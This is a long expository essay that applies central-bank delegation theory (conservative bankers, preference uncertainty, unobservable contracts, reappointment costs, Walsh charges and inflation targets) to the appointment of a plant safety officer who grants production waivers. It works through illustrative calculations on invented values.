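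The case for choosing a stricter pool may not hold if stricter pools are also more mixed. People who present themselves as very cautious might include both experienced engineers and candidates who have merely learned what to say. Suppose that v is 0.25 in a pool with an average weight of 1.9, and rises by more than about 0.2 for each unit increase in that average. The extra uncertainty then outweighs the benefit of lower leniency, and management should not choose a pool with an average above 1.9.

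The assumption that η is unrelated to the shock could also fail. It is reasonable for a fixed trait, but an officer's caution may weaken in bad months, when everyone on the site is pressing her for waivers. If η and ε have a positive covariance c, average leniency becomes (T + c)/w. With the plant's values, v = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5, and average leniency is 50% higher than if her caution held steady. The extra leniency brings no benefit, because the teams plan on it too.

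An officer might share management's caution weight exactly and still want a different level of output. Muscatelli considers this as well. In his monetary version, nobody knows for certain how far unemployment can fall before inflation picks up, and the central banker may aim for the wrong level. Suppose that the officer's output target differs from management's by a random amount with variance s², and that a penalty has already removed the average leniency. Her best weight is then

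ω + (1 + ω)s²/σ².

With s² = 1, this is 1.5. A strict officer pursues any output target less vigorously, so a mistaken target does less damage. The drawback is again a weaker response to genuine shocks, which is why the variance of those shocks is in the denominator. Muscatelli warns that a fixed output target, though seemingly simpler, could jeopardise the inflation target altogether if nobody knows the right level and the officer is given the wrong one.

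### Independence and caution together

An officer's views affect policy only to the extent that she can act on them. *Central Bank Independence and Conservatism under Uncertainty* (Hefeker and Zimmer, 2011) separates the central banker's preferences from her independence. Earlier models had usually merged the two into a single number. In the paper's model, policy minimises a weighted average of the bank's loss and the government's. The weight on the bank's loss, γ, measures its independence and runs from 0 to 1. The government knows how much the bank dislikes inflation but is unsure what output the bank will aim for, perhaps because the bank misjudges what the economy can produce.

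A conservative banker is useful in this model because the bank would otherwise respond too weakly to lasting rises in costs, even though it has no temptation to raise average inflation. Economists call this weak response the stabilisation bias. Firms set prices today partly according to the inflation they expect tomorrow, so if a rise in costs is likely to last, a bank that people expect to respond firmly later will face less inflation now. A bank that decides afresh each period ignores this benefit.

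When the bank's output target is certain, independence and conservatism are substitutes. The best extra conservatism is inversely proportional to the bank's independence, γ, so a bank with half the independence needs a banker whose dislike of inflation exceeds the government's by twice as much. When the target is very uncertain, the relation can reverse. More independence gives the bank's unpredictable target more influence on the economy, and society is then better off with a more conservative banker, who dampens that influence. The reversal is clearest when cost shocks do not persist, because Hefeker and Zimmer's condition then makes the best extra conservatism directly proportional to γ. But without persistent shocks there is also no stabilisation bias to correct, and a government free to choose would give the bank no independence.

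Hefeker and Zimmer suggest that this may help to explain why the European Central Bank is both highly independent and highly conservative, a combination that is hard to justify if independence and conservatism substitute for each other. They argue that the bank's goal for prices is clear but its goal for output is less so. They are interpreting the bank's design, not testing the model.

In a version of the model for the plant, the officer's weights have a hidden component with variance v, as in Muscatelli. If decisions give weight γ to the officer's loss and 1 − γ to management's, their average caution is ω + γ(w − ω), where ω is management's caution and w is the officer's average caution. The variance of the hidden component falls from v to γ²v.

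| | v = 0.25 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average weight, half independent (γ = ½) | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Best average weight, fully independent (γ = 1) | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Management's loss, half independent | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| Management's loss, fully independent | 1.89 | 2.11 |

At v = 0.25, a more independent officer should be milder, as in the models without uncertainty. At v = 1, she should be stricter, as Hefeker and Zimmer found, although their model differs from this one in what is uncertain and why strictness is useful. The direction reverses at a v of roughly 0.75. At that point a fully independent officer is already worse than no officer, so the reversal matters mainly if the plant's management is obliged to appoint one.

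Keeping some influence over the officer and recruiting a stricter one to compensate produces the lower losses in the half-independent rows only if management's influence stays at one half every month and the teams know this. If management pressed harder after the teams had planned, the commitment problem would return.

### Appointing a board

Muscatelli mentions appointing a board as another remedy for uncertain preferences. If four officers from the same pool decide by averaging their weights, and their hidden components are unrelated, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. The best average weight is then close to 2.0 and management's loss is 1.78, as low as with the half-independent officer, and management doesn't have to interfere. The benefit is smaller if the members' hidden components are correlated. With a correlation of one half, which could easily arise if they all trained in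 the same inspectorate, the loss is 1.84.

*Optimal Conservatism and Collective Monetary Policymaking under Uncertainty* (Hefeker and Zimmer, 2014) develops the idea for central banks whose committee members have uncertain output targets. The extra conservatism needed falls as the committee grows. It is always higher if members vote than if they average their views, because the middle member's target, which decides a vote, varies more than the average. With three members and normally distributed targets, averaging cuts the variance to 33 per cent of a single member's, compared with about 45 per cent for voting. An organisation that cannot recruit anyone stricter might therefore get part of the same benefit by having its safety committee average members' views instead of voting.

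### Choosing for the worst case

All of these calculations average over the officers management might get, so management needs to know how likely each one is. If it has no idea, it could instead use a worst-case rule and choose the pool whose least favourable officer would do the least damage.

The rule can remove the case for a stricter pool. In the plant with no output target, only the officer sees the shocks, and management would like her to offset half of each one. Suppose η is again +½ or −½. Officers from a pool with an average weight of 1 offset either 25 or 75 per cent, and the loss is 1.25 in both cases. Officers from a pool with an average weight of 1.5 offset 20 or 60 per cent, with losses of 1.36 and 1.04. The second pool has a lower average loss, 1.20, but a higher worst-case loss. A management that looks only at the worst case therefore recruits from the pool whose average weight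 matches its own, so the ally principle holds again.

With the output target back at 1, the commitment problem is still a reason to appoint an officer stricter than management. Suppose the teams learn which kind of officer they have before they plan, so the earlier formula gives the loss for each kind.

| Average weight of the pool | Loss with the lenient officer | Loss with the strict officer | Average loss |
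|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.08 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.91 |

The worst-case rule selects an average weight of 2.05. This is well below 2.5 because management guards against an officer who turns out too strict as well as one who turns out too lenient. Even at this weight, the appointment barely passes the test, since management could have had 2.00 by deciding for itself.

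Sorge (2013), in *Robust delegation with uncertain monetary policy preferences*, applies a worst-case rule to the appointment of a central banker. Society does not know how the banker's preferences differ from what it intended and cannot assign probabilities to the difference, so it minimises the largest welfare loss that could result. Sorge finds that the best appointee may be more or less conservative than she would be under certainty, depending on the model. For parameters he considers reasonable, he reverses Rogoff's conclusion and finds that society should appoint someone who cares less about inflation than it does.

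The plant model cannot produce that reversal, because any officer with a relative weight below 1 does worse than management deciding for itself, and a pool with an average below 1 must contain such officers. The worst-case rule alone therefore cannot explain it. One plausible explanation is that models differ in whether excessive leniency or excessive strictness does more harm. In the plant, the loss with a known officer is 1.73 at the best weight of 1.9, 1.80 at 2.9 and 2.12 at 0.9, so excessive leniency is much more harmful. If excessive strictness were more harmful, a planner guarding against the worst case would favor leniency. Sorge cites an earlier article by Peter Tillmann whose subtitle includes the words "too conservative is more costly than too liberal". This makes the explanation more likely, but it remains an inference, and Sorge is not known to have established it.

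In *Further Results on Preference Uncertainty and Monetary Conservatism*, Morimoto (2018) finds that liberal central bankers are desirable when uncertainty about their preferences is strong, and more so when the Phillips curve is flat, meaning that changes in output have little effect on inflation. A strict banker then has to give up a lot of output to lower inflation slightly, which would make excessive strictness harmful. But when a committee sets policy, as in most countries, Morimoto finds that conservative bankers are best for standard parameter values. The reversal Sorge found therefore seems most relevant to a single officer with wide powers whose strictness achieves little for the output lost.

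Planning for the worst case can favour either more or less caution. Tillmann (2009), in *The stabilization bias and robust monetary policy delegation*, applies a similar worst-case rule to an economy in which the banker's preferences are known but the persistence of shocks is not. Greater uncertainty about persistence makes the stabilisation bias larger, so the best banker is more conservative. Hefeker and Zimmer's work on committees finds that the worst case also calls for more conservatism when society doesn't know whether members average their views or vote. By contrast, Diana and Sidiropoulos (2006), in *Robust Control and Monetary Policy Delegation*, find that a government becomes less willing to delegate to a conservative when it is unsure of its whole model of the economy in ways it cannot specify.

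At the plant, the effect of the worst-case rule depends on what management is unsure about. Suppose management accepts that η averages zero but knows only that v is at most 0.40. A larger v always increases the loss, so the worst case is 0.40, and management should recruit at an average weight of 2.9. This choice is stricter than the one a best guess of 0.25 for v would give, whereas the worst-case rule led to a milder choice when applied to the individual officer. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) uses the same criterion to decide what range of actions an agent should be allowed.

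### Finding out which case applies

To average over the pool, management needs only the mean and variance of η, because the loss is quadratic. It can estimate the variance, v, from earlier officers. Each officer grants 1 − η times the typical leniency, so v equals the variance of the officers' average leniencies divided by the square of their mean. If four former officers from the same inspectorate granted averages of 5, 8, 12 and 15 waivers a month in similar plants, the mean is 10, the sample variance is about 19 and v is about 0.19. Management should then look for an average weight of about 2.4.

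Four officers are a very small sample, and differences between their plants could account for much of the variation. The calculation also treats every waiver alike. But a rough estimate may be enough to decide whether to appoint at all, since 0.19 is far enough below the break-even value of 0.55 to leave some room for error. In a plant with a shock variance of 16, where the break-even value is 0.04, the same record would be a strong reason for management to keep the decision. If there are no comparable officers, the worst-case rule is easier to defend, at least until the new officer's own decisions provide some evidence.

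Records can also show whether candidates are systematically more lenient than they appear. If the average η is −0.2 instead of zero, because people overstate their caution to get the job, and the variance is still 0.25, the best apparent average weight rises from 2.5 to about 3.0. Unlike the variance, this overstatement does little harm once management knows its size, because management can compensate by recruiting from a pool that looks stricter.

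For the plant, whether management has a commitment problem matters more than which of the two rules it uses. If the teams plan the same way whoever is in charge, the best average weight at v = 0.25 is 1.5, or 1 under a worst-case rule. If their planning depends on who is in charge, it is 2.5, or 2.05 under the worst-case rule. A management that is sure it has the problem can reasonably recruit someone stricter than itself without choosing between the rules.

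## Making the appointment visible and hard to reverse

The gain from a strict officer comes from what the production teams expect when they plan. Up to now they have known her weight, or at least the average weight of her pool. Suppose instead that management announces an officer with a weight of 1.9 and the teams have no way to check. They plan on average leniency of 1/1.9, or about 0.53. For given plans, an officer with weight w leaves management with an expected loss of

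½[(w² + ω)/(1 + w)²] × [(lᵉ + T)² + σ²].

Only the first bracket depends on w, and it is smallest at w = ω. Management therefore does best by secretly appointing someone who shares its own weight of 1. This officer grants average leniency of 0.76. The unexpected waivers raise average output by 0.24, and the loss falls from 1.73 to 1.58.

The teams can also work out that w = ω is best for management whatever they expect, so they have no reason to believe an announcement of any other weight. They plan on leniency of 1.00, and the loss returns to 2.00, the same as if management had appointed nobody. If management truthfully announces an officer with a weight of 1.9 and the teams don't believe it, the loss is even higher, at 2.19, because she refuses waivers that the teams were counting on.

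### Contracts that outsiders cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract cannot commit the party who signs it if outsiders cannot see it, in the sense that hiring an agent leaves the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only her own. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explain that an outsider cannot adjust his behaviour to a contract he does not see. The principal therefore takes that behaviour as given and writes a contract that makes the agent respond to it in the principal's own interest, so the agent does what the principal would have done.

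Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting her to work hard, and if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms the principal includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk with her may commit her as a side effect.

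For example, management may be unable to see how thoroughly the officer inspects, so it may tie much of her pay to the accident record to make her inspect properly. This would also make her stricter about waivers than management is. The teams would not need to read her contract to know this, because they could work out that any sensible contract for her job would tie her pay to the accident record. They could not infer this if she would inspect just as carefully for a flat salary.

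### The chance of being found out

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders cannot observe it and the principal could have played the game in person. The benefit depends on how likely outsiders are to observe the delegation after all, whether the game can be repeated, and whether the delegation is "incentive" or "instructive". Koçkesen and Ok explain that an incentive contract links the agent's pay to her performance, while an instructive one gives her a strategy she must follow. Appointing an officer for her own caution is closer to incentive delegation, since she decides according to her own preferences.

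The plant's equations can show how much a chance of discovery might matter. Suppose that the teams learn the officer's true weight before they plan with probability q, and otherwise rely on what they think management would have chosen. The weight that management appoints then satisfies

σ²(w − ω)/(1 + w)³ + (1 − q)T²(w − ω)/[w²(1 + w)] = qωT²/w³.

At q = 1 this is the earlier condition for the best officer, and at q = 0 it gives w = ω.

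| Chance that the teams learn the officer's weight | Weight that management appoints | Management's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.92 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.77 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 1.73 |

Most of the gain remains even if the teams have only a 50% chance of discovering the officer's extra strictness. A little extra strictness does management so little harm that even a modest chance of the teams noticing it makes it worthwhile.

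Repetition gives management another reason to be honest. A secretly lenient officer reduces management's loss by about 0.15 a month. But if the teams discover the truth at the end of the month and plan on full leniency for the next, management's loss in that next month is 0.27 higher than if they had trusted the announcement. A management that cares about next month nearly as much as this one would not try it.

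But the teams may be slow to find out. The secret officer's average leniency is 0.76 instead of 0.53, and it varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 1. If the teams see only how many waivers she grants and compare averages, the gap would take about 70 months to reach two standard errors. Even if management counted distant months as much as near ones, it would need to expect roughly 40 months of mistrust after that to be deterred. If the plant publishes every decision with its circumstances, the teams can see the shock as well as the waivers, and in the model they can then calculate her weight from a single month.

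### A visible appointment with hidden instructions

The teams may know that there is an officer without knowing her terms. Koçkesen and Ok study this case, in which an outsider can see whether he is dealing with the principal or an agent, but cannot see the agent's contract. Hiring the agent costs money. They argue that a principal would be unlikely to pay for an agent who behaved just as he would, so an outsider who sees him hire one may infer something about the agent's instructions.

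The paper's example is an ultimatum game. In a plant version, a contractor makes a single offer for a job, which the plant can accept or refuse. If the plant accepts a low offer, with few safety measures, the contractor gets 5 and the plant gets 1. If it accepts a high offer, the contractor gets 1 and the plant gets 5. If it refuses, both get nothing. The plant would rather have 1 than nothing, so it would accept a low offer, and the contractor therefore makes one. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the contractor makes a high offer because the plant threatens to refuse a low one, but that threat is not credible.

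Now the plant can hire an agent to answer for it. She accepts the job if she expects to earn at least what she could earn elsewhere, and her pay and the cost of drawing up the contract total less than 4. The plant can choose a tough contract, which pays her only if she refuses a low offer or accepts a high one, or a weak contract, which pays her only if she accepts, whatever the offer. If the contractor could read the contract, the plant would choose the tough one and receive a high offer.

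If the contractor can see only that the plant has hired an agent, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the plant hires nobody and accepts a low offer. It doesn't hire because the contractor would believe that any agent he unexpectedly met had a weak contract with a probability of at least one in five, so he would be likely to offer low anyway. In the other, the plant hires an agent whose contract is tough with a probability of at least four in five, and the contractor offers high. The threshold is the same in both because, if p is the probability of a tough contract, a low offer earns the contractor 5(1 − p) on average and a high offer earns him 1, so he prefers to offer high when p exceeds 4/5.

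Koçkesen and Ok argue that the equilibrium without an agent rests on an unreasonable belief. Suppose hiring an agent costs 1 in total. A plant that hired her on a weak contract and received a low offer would end up with 0, but could have had 1 by answering for itself. Because hiring takes time and deliberation, a contractor who unexpectedly meets an agent might more reasonably conclude that he had misjudged which equilibrium the plant was playing than that the plant had hired her by mistake. He offers high in every equilibrium in which the plant hires an agent. If he reasons this way and offers high, the plant nets 4 and hiring her was worthwhile.

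They extend the argument to a large class of games in which the players move in turn. If the cost is low enough, the principal will hire an agent whenever the game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for him than the outcome without an agent, provided the outsider behaves rationally at every point. This result depends on their rule for interpreting unexpected moves, and the evidence for such rules is thin. They describe experimental results on a related kind of inference as mixed. They also cite an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) whose results do not fit any of the theories well, although its subjects could not choose to play without a delegate and had different contracts available.

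The argument does not apply to a hidden caution weight in the running model. In the ultimatum game, toughness does the plant no harm once the contractor makes a high offer, because the agent never has to refuse. The waiver officer's strictness, by contrast, affects her response to every shock, and whatever the teams have planned, management would prefer that she had the same weight as its own. If each team is too small to influence her and only tries to forecast correctly, the waiver game has a single equilibrium outcome, with average leniency of 1.00. A visible appointment with a hidden weight therefore leaves the loss at 2.00, plus her salary.

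The flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example is closer to the ultimatum game. The government loses nothing by refusing to build levees if nobody settles there. If the settlers act as one party, a visible and expensive decision to give a separate agency control over levees might deter them, even if they never see the agency's instructions. The same may be true of safety decisions where the officer's main task is to threaten a refusal that she rarely has to carry out.

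### Changing the terms afterwards

This assumes that the principal and the agent keep to their contract. Suppose the contractor makes a low offer to an agent with a tough contract. The plant could gain 1 by cancelling the contract and letting her accept, and could share the gain with her. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that if the two can renegotiate freely at any time, and both know everything that has happened, delegation commits nobody to anything, whether or not outsiders can see the contract. Delegation can still work as a commitment if renegotiation is costly. In their example, the tough contract stays in place if writing a new one costs as much as writing the original and that cost is at least 1.

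The principal's ignorance can also protect the contract from renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, analyse a principal who sees what the agent does but not what the other side did first. In their ultimatum game, an accepted low offer gives the proposer 2 and the agent's side 1, while an accepted high offer gives the proposer 1 and the agent's side 2. The agent keeps whatever her side earns, but must pay the principal 2 if she accepts and ½ if she refuses. After a low offer, she would lose 1 by accepting and ½ by refusing, so she refuses. She would like to negotiate a smaller payment for accepting, but the principal cannot tell her apart from an agent who has received a high offer and wants to keep part of the proceeds. He turns her down, and the proposer, foreseeing this, makes a high offer.

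This protection does not work in every game. In another of their examples, a low payment for one action is not enough. The agent can propose a flat payment of 2.5 that leaves the principal better off whatever the other side has done, and the principal accepts, so the original contract has no effect. At a plant, managers who see only a count of refusals may be harder to talk into an exception than managers who read every file. But the teams need those files to learn how strict the officer is, and anything the plant publishes to them will also reach management. If the plant published the files after the month ended, the teams could use them in their next plans, and management would be less tempted to reopen a decision while the unit is waiting.

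### Who can dismiss the officer

Somebody must have the power to appoint and dismiss the officer, and that person may face the same temptation as management did. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, makes this objection to contracts between governments and central banks, arguing that they "merely relocate" the motive for going back on a policy. The plant's management still chooses the officer who now decides on waivers.

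McCallum also denies that a central bank without a binding commitment must produce too much inflation. The bank chooses its average rate of inflation separately from its response to disturbances, so it can keep the average low and still respond. Management could likewise follow l = −ε/2 without appointing anyone. In the standard model, however, management gains by breaking that rule once the teams have planned for it. McCallum's view is more plausible for a management that expects to run the plant for decades than for one judged on this year's output.

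Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turns the objection about relocation into a model. A government announces a penalty that its central bank will pay for inflation. The public forms its expectations, and the government then sets the actual penalty before the bank acts. If the two penalties differ, the government bears a "reappointment cost" proportional to the square of the difference. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out the formulas. With the plant's values and no shocks, average leniency is

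1/(1 + 4φ),

where φ measures how much management minds the cost of changing the terms. If changes are free, φ is zero and leniency is 1.00, as if there were no officer. At φ = 1 it is 0.20. Management announces a penalty of 1.2 and then applies one of 0.8, when a penalty of 1 would have removed the unwanted leniency completely if the teams could rely on it. Its loss is 0.60, compared with 1.00 when it decides for itself and 0.50 under full commitment. Leniency reaches zero only if φ is infinite.

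That last result depends on the form of the cost. When the cost is quadratic, very small changes cost almost nothing, so management always makes some change. Jensen chose this form because the terms represent a whole system of rules, in which a small amendment should cost less than a large one. But dismissing a named officer is not a small amendment. If any change costs management a fixed amount and there are no shocks, an amount above 0.25 is enough to protect a penalty that removes all the leniency, because management could gain at most 0.25 by surprising the teams. Rotondi mentions work by Lohmann (1992) in which such a fixed cost matters more than the size of the change.

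Jensen's other, less expected result is that the reappointment cost makes it harder for management to maintain a perfect reputation for zero leniency, although it improves matters if that reputation has failed. Suppose that the teams respond to any lapse by expecting the worst for one period. If management decides for itself, it gains 0.25 from a lapse and loses 0.50 in the next period, so it resists as long as it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. With an officer and φ = 1, it gains only 0.083 from a lapse, but it also loses only 0.10 from the mistrust that follows, because the reappointment cost keeps leniency fairly low even then. Management now resists only if it values the next period at least 0.83 times as much as the present one.

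Rotondi reviews several replies. Persson and Tabellini argued in 1997 that the deterrent to changing the institution needs to last only as long as existing wage contracts, and that it could be a loss of reputation. Others showed that delegation can help if the public sees its terms more clearly than the policy itself. Jensen objected that this assumes the terms can't be changed secretly. Rotondi adds that the central banker may have her own reputation to protect, and finds that high reappointment costs can then be enough, even if they aren't prohibitive. An officer who hopes to work at other plants may similarly refuse a quiet change of policy.

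Persson and Tabellini's point about timing suggests a way to discourage management from dismissing the officer. Once the teams have planned for an officer with a weight of 1.9, management gains by replacing her with someone who shares its own weight. The gain is 0.06 in a month without a shock, 0.30 after a shock of −2 and 0.74 after a shock of −4. If the shocks are normally distributed, management would be tempted to replace her in about one month in six with a removal cost of 0.30, and in about one in forty with a cost of 0.74. But if a dismissal takes effect only after the teams have had time to make new plans, it doesn't surprise them, and management's loss rises from 1.73 to 2.00. A public notice period longer than the teams' planning period could therefore provide much of the protection of a high removal cost.

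But real planning periods overlap. The teams may arrange cover a month ahead but order a spare compressor a year ahead, so a month's notice would protect only some of their preparation.

Another response to McCallum is to give the power to dismiss the officer to someone who does not gain from surprise output. For example, the plant's licence might require a regulator to approve the officer's removal. This moves the problem to a party with less reason to misuse the power, although the regulator may have its own aims and a caution weight that management did not choose.

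### How long the officer should stay

Management hardly commits itself to anything by appointing an officer it can dismiss at any moment, but if it can never dismiss her, it may be stuck with an officer who has the wrong weight. In the earlier pool with an average weight of 2.5, half the officers have a relative weight of about 1.3 and half have a weight of 6. Once everyone knows which kind the plant has, the stricter kind is slightly worse than having no officer. If management can replace a strict officer until it finds a milder one, its loss falls from the pool's average of 1.91 to 1.80.

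Management will use this power well if the review comes before the teams plan. At that point, it would replace the officer with a weight of 6 and keep the one with a weight of 1.3, which is what it should do by its own long-run standard. Once the teams have planned, it would like to replace both with someone who shares its own weight. A fixed term with a review at the end, early enough for the teams to take the result into account, therefore lets management correct a bad appointment without exposing a good one to the pressures of a bad month.

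The weight that suits the plant can also change, because a plant with more erratic output needs a milder officer. A plant that expects to change its process in three years therefore has a reason not to offer a ten-year term.

Tenure also affects how well the officer does her job. Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, compare a politician who faces an election with an appointed official who stays for both periods of their model. Everyone has the same preferences and the model leaves out the commitment problem, so its benefits of tenure add to those discussed so far. An official's probability of predicting the right policy is ½ plus amounts that depend on her ability and effort. Her effort in the first period also improves her predictions in the second if she is still in office, so an official with a secure post has more reason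 to make that effort.

Job security also frees her from following public opinion. Voters will doubt a politician's ability if he alone is wrong, but they learn nothing about his judgement if he makes the same mistake as everyone else. He may therefore follow the majority even when he has better information. Similarly, an officer whose contract comes up every January could hesitate to order a shutdown based on her own inspection if everyone else on the site believes that a valve is sound.

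The drawback in Eggertsson and Le Borgne's model is that nobody can dismiss an official who proves incompetent. They point out that governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, or the remainder of a term if they replace someone who left early, and that Supreme Court justices serve for life. Delegation to a long-serving official is more attractive when the task is complex, because experience matters more, and less attractive to the politician when ability is hard to judge beforehand. Process safety is complex in this sense, and the ability of a candidate from another industry may be very hard to judge. A longer term after a first review would suit such a case, although the officer may agree with people until then in order to pass the review.

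A board with staggered terms reduces what management can gain from a surprise appointment and still lets it correct a persistent mistake, though only over several years. Suppose four members average their weights, the average is 1.9, and only one seat comes up each year. If management unexpectedly fills that seat with someone who shares its own weight, the average falls to about 1.7. Management then gains about 0.05 a month until the teams notice, a third of what it could gain by replacing a single officer.

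### Choosing the protections

These protections deal with different problems, so a plant that adopts only one of them may gain little.

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public terms | Secret changes to the officer's pay, powers or length of service | The terms do not reveal her caution weight |
| Published decisions, with their circumstances | Teams' uncertainty about how strict she is | Management can still dismiss her once the teams have planned |
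| Fixed tenure | Dismissal in a bad month, and pressure to follow the site's opinion | A weight or ability that proves wrong |
| Cost of removal | Dismissal where management can break or amend the fixed term | Very large shocks, and a bad officer who is expensive to replace |

Public terms can do more if they specify who is eligible for the post. Suppose that management learns each candidate's weight in private, while the teams know only that the officer must come from a pool with weights between 1.3 and 6. Management picks someone with a weight of 1.3, because she is closest to its own view. The teams foresee this, and the loss is 1.80. With no eligibility rule, management would choose someone with a weight of 1, and the loss would be 2.00. A rule that excluded everyone milder than 1.9 would reduce the loss to 1.73, without the teams learning anything about the individual. The difficulty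 is finding a qualification that the teams can check and that mild candidates don't have.

Publishing the terms of the appointment cannot prove that there are no other terms. Rotondi cites Obstfeld and Rogoff's warning that a government might compensate its central banker, openly or in secret, for what he loses by allowing inflation. Chortareas and Miller (2002), in *Central Banker Contracts, Incomplete Information, and Monetary Policy Surprises*, raise the possibility that an interest group offers the banker a contract that cancels out the government's. At the plant, the production director might let the officer know that accommodating production would lead to a well-paid operations job. A public rule against moving from the safety post into production for some years would make that promise less valuable.

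Chortareas and Miller conclude that incentive schemes for central bankers need a broader constitutional arrangement that can withstand pressure from any particular policymaker. For the plant, this means putting the officer's term, notice period and grounds for removal in a document that a new site manager cannot amend alone, such as the company's articles or its operating licence. The harder these rules are to amend, the more important it is that they fix only how she is appointed and removed, so that the plant can look for an officer who puts a different weight on safety when her term ends.

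## Adding penalties and targets

A contract cannot depend on the officer's caution weight, but it can depend on the waivers she grants, because the plant keeps a log of them that an outsider could check. Management can charge her for each waiver, or set a target level of leniency and hold her to it. Economists worked out both arrangements for central banks in the 1990s to avoid the drawback of Rogoff's remedy, which is that a stricter officer also responds less to shocks.

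The figures for the plant are again arithmetic on invented values.

### A charge for each waiver

The economist Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a government could remove excess inflation by charging its central banker an amount proportional to inflation. Muscatelli credits the approach jointly to him and to Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who published a version in 1993. At the plant, an officer who shares management's weight would minimise

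½[(y − T)² + ωl²] + αl,

where α is the charge for each unit of leniency. For given plans she chooses l = (lᵉ + T − α − ε)/(1 + ω), so the teams expect average leniency of (T − α)/ω. If management sets α = T, they expect none, and her rule becomes l = −ε/(1 + ω). This is the rule management would follow if it could bind itself in advance, and it gives the benchmark loss of 1.50.

The charge removes the officer's temptation to grant waivers in a month with no shock. If the teams expect no waivers in such a month, output is T below its target and the first small waiver is worth T per unit to her, so a charge of T per unit cancels the gain. Because the charge per unit is the same every month, it does not change how much she adjusts after a shock. After a shock of −2 she grants leniency of 1.00 and pays 1.00, and after a shock of +2 she is stricter than the rule book by 1.00 and receives 1.00.

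The payments average zero, but some managers would object to rewarding an officer for extra shutdowns. If they charged her for leniency but paid her nothing for strictness, she would be too lenient in good months, when the charge no longer applied.

### A target stricter than the real aim

A target can replace the charge. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, Conservative Central Banks and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that a suitable inflation target has the same effect as Walsh's charge, provided that a change in output or unemployment does not persist into later periods. Suppose management tells the officer to aim for leniency of k, and she minimises

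½[(y − T)² + ω(l − k)²].

The teams then expect k + T/ω, so management sets k = −T/ω, or −1, to bring this to zero. It asks her to be stricter than the rule book by 1, knowing that temptation will make her miss this target by 1 on average. The loss is again 1.50.

The two arrangements agree because, with k = −T/ω, the squared term expands to ½ωl² + Tl plus a constant. The term ½ωl² is the officer's ordinary dislike of leniency, and Tl is a penalty of T per unit of leniency.

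Muscatelli points out that real inflation targets are not set this way. Countries such as Canada and New Zealand set theirs at or slightly above the inflation rate they wanted, and their central banks did not routinely overshoot. A plant would also find it awkward to hold an officer to account for a target it expects her to miss every year.

### When the officer's weight is hidden

Now let the officer come from a pool that agrees with management on average, with a hidden component η that shifts weight between output and harm. With a charge in place, she chooses

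l = [(1 − η)(lᵉ + T − ε) − α]/(1 + ω).

The teams still expect (T − α)/ω, but a charge of T now cancels the temptation only on average. If η is +½ for the strict officer and −½ for the lenient one, they put weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on output. Their temptations in a month with no shock are therefore also 0.5 and 1.5, so a charge of 1 is too high for the strict officer and too low for the lenient one.

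The charge affects two parts of management's expected loss. Apart from a factor of ½, they are

ωlᵉ² + v(lᵉ + T)²/(1 + ω).

The term on the left is the cost of average leniency, or of average strictness if lᵉ is negative. The other is the cost of the officer's departures from what the teams expected. The sum is smallest when lᵉ = −vT/(ω(1 + ω) + v), and since α = T − ωlᵉ, the best charge is

α = T(1 + ω)(ω + v)/(ω(1 + ω) + v),

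which is Muscatelli's formula. It gives T when v is zero and more than T otherwise. A slightly higher charge makes the teams prepare for somewhat more strictness than the rule book requires, so output starts closer to its target. Officers who disagree about how much output matters then have a smaller shortfall to disagree about. Starting from α = T, a small increase reduces the departures at almost no cost, because average leniency is already at its best level of zero.

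With v = 0.25, the best charge is about 1.11, average leniency is −0.11 and the loss is about 1.81. Without a charge, the same pool gives a loss of 2.50. Most of the reduction comes from having a charge at all, since leaving the charge at 1 would raise the loss by less than 0.01.

The target does much worse than a flat charge. An officer who dislikes missing a target of −1 behaves as if she faced a charge equal to her own weight on harm. The strict officer has a weight of 1.5 and a temptation of 0.5, while the lenient officer has a weight of 0.5 and a temptation of 1.5. For each officer, the charge differs from the temptation by 1, twice the difference under a flat charge. The loss is 2.00, so management does no better than if it decided for itself.

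Muscatelli suggests that governments may still prefer targets because they are more transparent. The best target is −T/ω however much officers differ, whereas the best charge depends on v. He also notes that even a charge set without regard to v does better than the target. At the plant, a flat charge of 1 gives a loss of 1.81, compared with 2.00 under the target, so not knowing v is a poor reason to choose the target.

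Muscatelli also considers a stricter target, which the banker must meet on average over two periods. The banker in this version has no temptation to push output above its normal level. Muscatelli finds that strict averaging can help if the banker's preferences are uncertain enough. But with the plant's values, it raises the loss over two months from 3.50 to 4.66. The officer must take back in the second month any leniency she grants in the first. The teams foresee this, so the second month's leniency does nothing to offset that month's shock. With ω at 1, strict averaging never helps, however uncertain her weight is. But it can help if management minds harm far more than lost output and the pool contains some very lenient officers.

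### Combining the instruments

A charge does not make a stricter officer redundant. If management recruits from a pool with an average weight of w but judges the result by its own weight, the best charge becomes

α = T(1 + w)[ω(1 + w) + (1 + ω)v]/[ω(1 + w)² + (1 + ω)v].

At v = 0.25, the best average weight is about 1.6. The charge stays at about 1.11, and the loss falls to about 1.74. A stricter pool still dampens the hidden component, but the best average is lower than the 2.5 management would choose without a charge, because the charge already corrects for average leniency.

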